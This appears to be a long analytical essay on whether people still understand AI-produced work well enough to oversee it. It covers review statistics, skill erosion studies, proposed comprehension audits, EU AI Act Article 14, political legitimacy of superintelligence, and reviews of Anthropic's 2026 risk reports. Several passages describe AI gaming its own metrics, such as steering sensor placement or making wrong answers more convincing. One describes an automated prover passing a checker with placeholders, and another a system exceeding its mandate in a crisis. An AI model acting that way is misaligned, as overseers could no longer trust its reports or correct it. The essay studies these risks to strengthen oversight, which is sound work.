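Bodkin and colleagues couldn't measure attention inside the companies, so they looked at open-source AI projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Their sample covered 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations. Programmers usually propose a change as a "pull request", which others can review and comment on before somebody merges it. The researchers compared early 2024, before AI agents were writing much code, with the period from October 2025 to June 2026. They counted a change as AI-written if it carried a trace such as a "Generated with Claude Code" footer. They put accounts that merged at least 300 changes in any one quarter in a separate group.

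| Merged changes | Share that another person reviewed | Human comments per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024, ordinary accounts | 77% | 3.96 |
| June 2026, no trace of AI | 79% | 1.82 |
| June 2026, traces of AI | 71% | 1.44 |
| June 2026, very high-volume accounts | 20% | 0.80 |

People still review most changes from ordinary accounts, but they write less than half as many comments per line as they did in 2024. Bodkin and colleagues take this as a sign that reviewers are paying less attention.

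The decline is real, though much of it comes from changes getting longer. The study's totals imply that the average reviewed change from an ordinary account grew from about 370 lines to about 600 for changes with no trace of AI, and to about 770 for those with traces of it. Comments per change fell much less, from about 1.45 to about 1.1 in both groups. Reviewers may give each change roughly the same attention regardless of its length, which would fit the volume argument well. But the line counts include automatically generated files, which rarely need comments.

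Comments are also a rough measure of comprehension, because a reviewer may understand a change and have nothing to say about it, or an automated reviewer may already have found the faults. Many AI tools leave no trace, so the "no trace" group probably contains plenty of AI-written code. Nobody checked what the high-volume accounts were submitting, and some of it may be routine updates. The gap in review rates between changes with and without traces of AI also disappears when the researchers give more weight to projects with more contributors. Only 17 percent of the changes carried a trace of AI by the end of the study, so these projects may be a poor guide to companies where AI writes most of the code.

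People could still read all the code a typical colleague submits if they made the time. The median regular contributor submitted about 17,700 lines in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 6,300 in early 2024. At five seconds a line, reading it all would take a colleague 25 hours a quarter, up from nine. Reading it all may no longer be realistic at the leading companies, where output per engineer has grown much faster.

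### Losing the ability to check

Unread work is more likely to do harm if people cannot go back and understand it when something goes wrong. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation undermines people's ability to do this. As *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* summarises her argument, the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose their skills and their awareness of what is going on. They are then least prepared to step in when they are most needed. A grid engineer who has spent three years approving switches that a machine proposed has had little practice in working them out herself. When the machine fails, she must do it alone, and probably in unusual conditions, since that is when machines tend to fail.

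Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested a related effect in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They gave 52 programmers 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several jobs at once. Half could use an AI assistant capable of writing complete, correct solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on reading code, finding bugs and the ideas behind the library. The AI group scored 17 percent lower, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.010). The gap was widest on the debugging questions, according to the software site Engineer's Codex. The AI group also wasn't significantly faster, partly because some people spent more than 30 percent of their time writing questions to the assistant.

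Quiz scores varied with how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin sorted people into six patterns of use from screen recordings. Average scores were between 24 and 39 percent in three of the patterns, including the one where people handed over the whole task. They were between 65 and 86 percent in the other three, where people asked for explanations or asked only about concepts. That is encouraging, but only 26 people had the assistant, so each pattern describes a handful of them. They also chose how to use it, and the more curious ones might have learned more anyway.

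The experiment is about people who never acquired a skill, whereas Bainbridge was writing about people who lose one they had. An hour with a new library can't show how an expert's understanding changes over three years. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) points out that companies' usage records show what people do with AI but not what they could do without it, and that controlled studies cover only narrow groups. So nobody can yet tell whether AI is eroding skills across the population.

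Novices matter because they are the next generation of reviewers. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) compares mathematical expertise to an officer corps, which a country can't produce on demand. George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics in 2026, and Harvard cut its doctoral intake by more than half. Park blames budget cuts more than AI, but suspects people find the cuts easier to accept when machines can do the mathematics.

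*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes "approval fatigue", in which users who must repeatedly give an agent permission to continue stop paying attention to what they are permitting. If developers then train the agent on those approvals, they may reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the next reviewer even less careful. Programmers' own accounts and research on older kinds of automation provide some evidence for approval fatigue. The paper presents the whole feedback loop as a risk and doesn't claim to have observed it.

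### How little can an overseer understand?

Oversight doesn't require understanding every line, but it does require some understanding. In *Position*, Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) define the Cognitive Integrity Threshold as the least understanding of a task that a person in a given role must keep, while working with AI, for her oversight to remain meaningful. Below this threshold, she can still complete the formal steps of oversight but can't govern the system.

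People can meet the threshold without being able to do the machine's job. A software developer doesn't need to remember a language's syntax, but she must be able to say which conditions the program has to preserve and how it could fail. Doctors may rely on AI to diagnose patients, but they must be able to list possible diagnoses, notice contradictions and recognise when to call for help. Lin and colleagues group these abilities into three: verifying results, reconstructing how the system reached them, and knowing where it stops being reliable.

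They distinguish this from being too trusting or inattentive. An engineer may be sceptical of every proposal and watch the screen all night but still not know what to do when an alarm goes off. Making the system more accurate doesn't solve the problem, because when failures are rarer, people have fewer chances to learn from them and fewer signs that they no longer understand the system.

Lin and colleagues also claim that oversight often collapses at a threshold instead of declining gradually, because AI makes up for missing understanding in routine work and the gap becomes visible only when something unusual happens. But a steady decline would look the same from outside. If an engineer's chance of handling an emergency falls by a few percentage points a year and emergencies are rare, the first one she fails to handle will seem like a sudden collapse. The difference matters for setting a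 minimum, because a regulator could try to find a real threshold, but if the decline is gradual she would have to decide how much risk to accept.

### An oral exam for engineers

Bodkin and colleagues propose to test directly whether people understand their work, and to stop the work when they don't. In a comprehension audit, independent experts with deep access to a company choose one piece of research or engineering, such as a completed experiment or a change to how a model learns. They study it without telling the team, then call in the people responsible at short notice for a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is responsible for all of it, even if AI agents did nearly everything.

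The contributors may use AI to find and display their work, but they must answer the auditors' questions themselves. No contributor has to know everything, as long as every important aspect is understood by someone who can answer questions about it. The auditors ask what the contributors understood when they approved the work, so studying just before the audit doesn't count. How detailed the answers must be depends on the subject.

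| Required depth | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Architecture and design, how the software behaves, and the process the team followed |
| Familiarity and due care | Main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited: no more than the field as a whole knows | The inside of the model and the root causes of its behaviour |

The last row makes the audits feasible, because nobody can fully explain a large neural network. But a team could therefore pass without knowing why its model behaves as it does. The audits help with unread work but do little about reasoning that people can't follow.

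Bodkin and colleagues illustrate an audit with an invented team whose software trains many versions of a model and automatically passes the best one on to other teams. The team lead explains the design well. Then an auditor asks what happens if a training run stops early, and he answers that the software leaves it out of the ranking. In fact, the code fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so a failed run could win on tests it never took. He doesn't know whether that has happened. The team fails the audit, although every change had gone through review on time. What-if questions like the auditor's separate comprehension from a memorised description.

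A team that fails must pause any release that depends on the work until the auditors confirm that it has closed the gap. After repeated failures, the company suspends that unit's authority to release anything, withdraws the affected releases and adds safeguards. For smaller gaps, the auditors can give a conditional pass with a deadline. Teams can appeal, and individuals aren't supposed to suffer for a bad result, because fear would give them a reason to hide what they don't know. Poor scientific judgment alone isn't grounds for failing. In a second invented case, an engineer passes despite a flawed analysis because he can say what he did and recognises the flaw when the auditor points it out.

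Auditors would examine only a sample. If people don't understand 25 percent of the work, 17 random audits have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If they don't understand 5 percent, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. Two auditors who together manage two audits a week would do 26 in three months, which would give them about a 74 percent chance of finding a failure in the 5 percent case. They could improve their odds by choosing suspicious cases, such as teams whose output has tripled while their review comments have nearly stopped.

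### What would the gate cost?

A trial at one company would take modest effort. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that 22 audits would take two auditors about three months, or 1,000 hours of their time, plus 150 hours of the company's, not counting the auditors' training and access. Nobody has run such a trial yet. Bodkin and colleagues also admit that if the auditors found no gaps, it would be unclear whether the staff understood their work or the audits were bad at detecting ignorance. The auditors could test this by including some teams that had deliberately not read their own code.

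If any piece of work might be audited, people would have to understand far more of it than the auditors ever sample. Audits are meant to have this effect, but it would slow the work more than the audits themselves. Suppose a project takes five days, including one spent understanding the results, and AI reduces the other four to almost nothing. The team can then finish about five times as fast, but no faster unless it skips the understanding. Anthropic has noted a similar limit in its own work, where human code review has become a bottleneck. A company in a race would resist audits because of this delay.

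Anthropic writes that a company that paused alone would mostly change who is in front. A company that waited for its staff to catch up could face the same problem on a smaller scale. Bodkin and colleagues reply that companies also have an interest in keeping control of their own systems. That interest probably won't be enough when a rival is about to release a better model, and Bodkin and colleagues themselves expect pressure to weaken the audits.

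A different objection is that human understanding may no longer be the best safeguard. Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed change to its code. The company looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and found that this review would have caught about a third of them before they reached users. The engineers who wrote that code were very good and had still missed those bugs. An automated reviewer also doesn't get tired after two hundred changes, and it might well have spotted how the invented team's software treated failed runs.

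This supports using automated review more strongly than it supports relying on it alone. Claude would also have missed two-thirds of the bugs, and models tend to make similar mistakes, so a second model may miss the same errors as the first. Park gives an example from mathematics. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points, and a research team had an automated system translate the disproof into Lean. Lean's library lacked some of the necessary number theory, so the system filled the gaps with placeholders that passed the checker but proved nothing, and it took people who knew the mathematics to find the problem.

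Bodkin and colleagues argue that nobody should accept AI review as a substitute for human understanding until there is strong evidence that doing so is safe. Their own proposal has no track record either, but the two can be used together. AI review can look for faults in every change, while audits test whether anyone would know what to do about the faults it misses.

Companies could also start with cheaper measures from *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They could plant known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers notice, have reviewers write down their own view before seeing the machine's, and make them regularly work without AI. The paper warns that managers could turn such tests into workplace surveillance. Users may also dislike tools that slow them down, and a company that competes on speed has little reason to overrule them. Bodkin and colleagues therefore want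 governments to eventually make audits compulsory. This would go well beyond Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which doesn't clearly specify how much the overseers of high-risk systems must understand.

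## What do law and political legitimacy require people to understand?

Article 14 is the EU AI Act's main rule on human oversight. It covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used by employers, police forces and electricity companies. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to:

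- properly understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override it;
- bring it to a halt in a safe state.

For the grid engineer, this means knowing when the system is reliable, reading its proposals correctly and being able to refuse them. Article 14 doesn't explicitly require her to know the system's reasons or its mechanism. She has to interpret the output taking into account "the interpretation tools and methods available", so if no tool can reveal the reasons, she probably doesn't have to know them. That limit is sensible for equipment whose weaknesses somebody has found by testing, but nobody may know when a superintelligence fails.

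### How much is "properly"?

The engineer must "properly understand" the system's relevant capacities and limitations, but only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". Article 14 contains no test of this. One supplier might give her a manual and an afternoon's training, while another might make her answer what-if questions about unfamiliar states of the grid. Both could claim to comply. Technical standards should narrow the range of acceptable approaches, but *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that they leave suppliers considerable discretion. For example, the standard on accuracy lists ways to measure it but sets no minimum level.

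A strict court could read the article as banning suppliers from selling a system for high-risk uses if nobody can work out when it fails, because nobody could oversee such a system effectively. A lenient court might accept the same system with a warning about over-reliance.

No court will have to choose soon. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Lawmakers said the technical standards and the national authorities weren't ready. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

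Suppliers also have some influence over whether the rules cover them. AI used in electricity supply counts as high-risk if it is a "safety component". Under the European Union's 2026 changes, a system qualifies if its supplier intends it to protect people or property, but not if the supplier intends it only to improve performance or efficiency. Relieving an overloaded line arguably does both, so a supplier might keep the engineer's assistant outside Article 14 by describing it as an efficiency tool.

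Gardhouse and colleagues think the article is a poor fit for AI agents even where it applies. It relies on overseers being able to see what a system is doing in real time and to halt or reverse it. An automatic cut-off works only if somebody has foreseen what should trigger it, and a system can't return to a safe state after an irreversible action. Another company often built the underlying model, so the supplier may know too little about it to tell the overseers where it fails. On Gardhouse and colleagues' reading, the Act requires a utility to appoint competent overseers and follow the supplier's instructions, but doesn't clearly require it to implement the supplier's oversight measures.

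### Rulers with minds like ours

The engineer can refuse the machine's proposals, but Rost considers a superintelligence with the authority to make binding decisions. He assumes favorable conditions. The system has one defined task, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty, and it genuinely tries to do it. Human institutions keep all their other powers, can suspend or dissolve the system, and must periodically renew its mandate.

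He still thinks the arrangement fails, because theories of government assume what he calls cognitive comparability, a rough match between the minds of rulers and ruled. Nobody had to state this assumption while all rulers were human. He finds it in three philosophers who disagree about much else.

John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only when it follows a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. Officials must be able to justify its use with reasons accessible to everyone, which Rawls called public reason. If citizens can't follow a superintelligence's reasons, they can't judge whether those reasons are acceptable. A defender of using such a system might reply that Rawls's test applies mainly to the constitution, not to every technical decision made under it. Citizens who can't follow monetary policy may still see good reasons for having an independent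 central bank, and they might accept a superintelligent treaty inspector on similar grounds. But they would need some way to check whether it kept to its mandate.

Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination. A person is unfree if somebody has uncontrolled power to interfere in her life, even if they never use it, as with a slave whose master is kind. Citizens avoid domination by the state only when they share control over it and can effectively contest what it does. Rost argues that a superintelligence would dominate people however kindly it behaved, as long as they had no practical way to overrule it. The remedy for an overbearing ministry is to reform it, but a superintelligence would dominate people because of a gap in ability that no institutional reform would close.

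Joseph Raz's account of authority offers the most hope that a system people can't comprehend could be legitimate, because it doesn't require them to understand the authority's reasoning. On his account, an authority is legitimate when people do better at what they already have reason to do by following its directives than by deciding for themselves. A patient with good reason to protect her kidneys, for example, may do that better by following her doctor's orders than by studying medicine. Rost adds that people must be able to assess the authority's track record for themselves.

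### Three checks that fail together

Rost explains accountability using the example of central banks, which democracies deliberately protect from day-to-day political control. He follows Mark Bovens in dividing accountability into transparency, answerability and the power to impose sanctions. A weakness in one of these checks needn't affect the others, so a bank may be vague about its reasoning and still be accountable. Legislators can question its governor with the help of their own economists and can appoint somebody else when the term ends.

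He expects all three to weaken at once with a superintelligence. Transparency depends on tools that can explain the system's reasoning. Answerability depends on a committee that can evaluate the system's testimony. Sanctions work only if the system can't evade them and the committee knows when to impose them. Suppose each check misses one bad decision in five. If the misses are independent, one bad decision in 125 gets past all three, but if all three checks rely on one committee's ability to judge the system, as many as one in five could.

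Legitimacy and non-domination depend on much the same ability, because citizens who can't evaluate a decision can neither accept its justification nor contest it effectively. Rost therefore concludes that legitimacy, accountability and non-domination all fail once overseers can no longer evaluate the agent.

The argument is weaker than it looks, because people can judge an agent's results without following its reasons. Voters can remove a government for leaving them without electricity even if none of them understands its energy policy. When people can't understand an agent's reasons, public reason suffers directly, but the other checks fail only if people can't evaluate the consequences either. Understanding also isn't enough to end domination, since a prisoner may understand her guard's reasons and still be unable to leave.

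Rost considers the objection that his test is rigged because he built it from democratic theories that were bound to reject a ruler nobody can understand. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same test, and that central banks largely meet its accountability standard. This is a fair defence of the test, but the example of central banks doesn't show whether legitimacy always requires comprehension.

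### Can a good record replace understanding?

Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but John Vane didn't show until 1971 that it works by blocking the body's production of prostaglandins. Doctors still aren't sure how lithium steadies the moods of people with bipolar disorder. They prescribe it because it helped patients in trials, and withholding it until somebody found the mechanism would be cruel. If people can rely on a drug without knowing how it works, perhaps they can also rely on a machine that is consistently right.

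The philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek developed a version of this idea for computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). They call it computational reliabilism. A scientist can be justified in believing a simulation's result, even if she could never follow all its steps, provided that the process producing it is reliable. They give four sources of evidence for that:

1. Verification and validation, which test whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether its results match the world.
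2. Robustness analysis, which tests whether the results survive changes to the model's assumptions.
3. The history of successful and unsuccessful uses of such methods.
4. Expert knowledge about the simulation and its subject.

This is a good argument that justified trust doesn't require following every step, but it still requires people to understand a lot. Somebody has to choose what to measure, recognise a failure and judge whether a new case resembles the old ones. The fourth source also gets weaker as the machine's knowledge moves beyond the experts'.

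A record of success is also weaker evidence than people tend to think, especially about rare disasters. Suppose the grid engineer's system has made 200 proposals without a failure. If failures are independent, a system that fails 1.5 percent of the time would do this about one time in twenty, so she can't confidently rule out that failure rate. To rule out a rate of one in 100,000 with the same confidence, she would need about 300,000 proposals without a failure, which would take 82 years at ten a day. The calculation also assumes that future cases resemble past ones.

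The record also covers only what people measured. In the late 1950s thalidomide seemed to be a safe sedative, but how well it worked as a sleeping pill was no evidence about what it did in pregnancy. In 1961 doctors found that it had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies.

Rost accepts that track records are the most promising basis for an AI's authority, but he also asks whether a good record entitles an AI to govern. The philosopher David Estlund calls it the expert/boss fallacy to infer that somebody who knows better is therefore entitled to give orders. A surgeon still needs a patient's consent to an operation, even if the patient has excellent evidence that the surgeon is right about it. So a good record may justify relying on a machine's advice, but it doesn't establish that the machine may govern anyone.

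### When the agent affects its own score

Rost's main answer to the track-record argument is that a superintelligence could anticipate and shape the measures by which people judge it. By contrast, aspirin does the same thing in a trial as at home, and tomorrow's weather doesn't depend on today's forecast.

This can happen without malice. Suppose a utility scores its grid system by the number of overloads that sensors record, and the system also advises where to install them. If training rewards a low score, the system could learn to recommend fewer sensors on the lines that overload most. The recorded number would fall while the grid got worse. Wen and colleagues saw a similar effect in an experiment with RLHF, where training for approval made wrong answers more convincing.

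Rost adds that the agent's decisions may change the world so much that nobody can tell how things would have gone without it. If it runs a country's economy for ten years and incomes rise by a fifth, nobody can observe the same country over those years without the agent. He also sees a regress. People need measures that capture what they care about to judge the agent, but they may need the agent's own superior grasp of how measures and values relate to check those measures.

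People have some defences against this. In most countries a statistics office, not the central bank, measures inflation, and the utility could likewise let someone else place the sensors. It could also use the system on randomly chosen evenings and compare them with the rest, as in a drug trial. These defences would work for frequent decisions with local effects, but not for a single worldwide decision or for an agent that could also influence the statistics office.

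The regress is also less serious for some outcomes than for others. Residents can notice a power outage without help, but it is much harder for them to tell whether a policy has slowly made their children worse at thinking for themselves, and they might have to ask the system under review. Even in treaty inspection, the task Rost suggests, people could check a reported violation more easily than they could discover one the agent had left out.

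### What safety decisions rest on in 2026

AI companies already decide whether to use and sell systems that they can't fully explain. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives the basis for one such decision. Its argument about misalignment, the risk that models act against their developers' intentions, has eight main claims. The company argues, for example, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that unknown severe misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment. The eight claims don't include one that anybody understands how the models reach their decisions. Part of the evidence is Anthropic's experience with earlier models.

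*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the 186-page document, reports that the company rated the risk as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues state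 that it removed nothing and that their conclusions didn't change.

Arguing that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited requires little understanding of the model. If it can't carry out a catastrophic plan, nobody needs to know whether it would try to. This argument gets weaker as models become more capable, and it can't be made for a superintelligence.

It is also getting harder to make for current models. In its August report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, although its best tests of that ability could no longer distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November and based on much fuller access, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning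 threshold. In May, METR (2026) had concluded that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its "very low" rating for the same kind of risk.

### Putting understanding on the record

Barrett and colleagues proposed their tests of an approver's understanding in August 2026 because documents alone may no longer show it. Engineers have long written safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. A good safety case used to be evidence that the engineers understood the system, but it is weaker evidence now that AI can produce a polished document and companies are rushing to release their products.

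The approver would have to understand four things: the argument that the system is safe, the system and its surroundings, the decision and what follows if it is wrong, and why this is the right decision to be considering. The first three are not enough without the fourth. For example, an executive might understand why a model is safe enough to release with extra monitoring but never have asked whether she should release it this year.

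Barrett and colleagues suggest deliberately making the approver's task harder. She would defend the case without AI assistance, then respond to a plausible AI-written argument that contains a logical flaw. She would also look for what they call pathological coherence, where a case is consistent only because someone left out a fact that didn't fit. She would treat unexplained unease as a reason to look further.

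They applied the method to an invented robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. The danger is that the agent secretly pursues its own aims. Trying to justify their understanding led them to revise the safety argument, the system and the decision, which suggests that the exercise is useful to the people who do it.

If the method were applied to Anthropic's report, an approver would have to record that she doesn't understand why the models behave as they do. Her decision may not depend on that gap as long as the case for approval rests on what the models can't do. When the next model can do those things, the gap she recorded becomes a reason not to approve. Barrett and colleagues note that it can be useful just to know that one can't understand a very advanced system, and a written record would show when that starts to matter.

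### From a halt to a short list of tasks

Yampolskiy draws the most drastic policy conclusion in *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024), where he argues that nobody should develop superintelligent systems without proof that people can control them. Many people want at least a pause. Rost reports that more than 133,000 people have signed the Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence, which calls for international action, and that the House of Lords debated a moratorium in early 2026.

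People could enforce a halt without understanding any model, because inspectors can count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use. The most serious objection is that a halt has to hold almost everywhere, against companies and governments that expect to gain a great deal by cheating or going first. Voluntary restraint has already proved fragile. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a dispute over the third version of Anthropic's safety policy, which dropped unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if the company couldn't provide enough assurance about risk. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, criticised the change, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended it as necessary for flexibility. A treaty could remove some of the pressure to go first, but violations may become steadily harder to detect as better training methods reduce the number of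 chips needed.

A halt until safety is proven might also never end. Even a hospital or airline couldn't prove that it will never kill anyone. Yampolskiy can answer that a hospital's mistakes don't threaten everybody at once, as a superintelligent system's could. That difference justifies a much higher standard than usual, but not a requirement of complete comprehension, and his impossibility arguments don't show that people could never understand enough.

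A milder policy would let machines advise but leave every decision to people. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use estimates from the COMPAS program but not treat them as decisive. Rost thinks this distinction works while the gap in ability between judge and machine is modest, because the judge can still form her own view. If she can't evaluate the advice and it has nearly always been right, she would need a very good reason to reject it, so in practice the advice would determine the decision.

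Rost suggests restricting a superintelligence to areas where people can assess the outcomes. This looks like the best of the proposals, because it lets the system work where people can check the results and requires no worldwide ban. But it would exclude some of the most valuable uses, such as treatments for ageing whose effects take decades to appear. A company or country that ignored the restriction might also gain an advantage over those that obeyed it.

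The restriction might not last even if everyone accepted it at first. Rost describes three ways it could erode. Legislatures might see how well the system does its first job and vote to give it others. The system might act outside its mandate in a crisis, and people pleased with the result would approve afterwards. Its work could also spread across blurred boundaries, since treaty inspection soon involves trade, energy and defence. Each extension could be democratic. He suggests constitutional limits that are hard to change, emergency rules agreed in advance, and an independent body to settle disputes about boundaries.

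Existing safeguards of this kind have a mixed record. The Roman Senate could appoint a dictator for up to six months, and in 458 BC Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis and resigned after sixteen days. But he was one man among people who could hold him to his promise. In the EU, national parliaments can object when they think a proposed law should be left to member states. They first reached the required number of objections in 2012, when twelve parliaments opposed a proposed regulation on the right to strike. The Commission could legally have gone ahead, but it withdrew the proposal, citing a lack of political support, without accepting that it had overstepped.

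Rost also considers having several superintelligent systems with different goals check one another. That would avoid relying on a single machine, and one system might expose another's attempt to shape its own score. However, today's models tend to make similar mistakes, so their agreement could be misleading. If the systems disagreed about a treaty violation and gave reasons nobody could follow, people would still have to decide which to believe.
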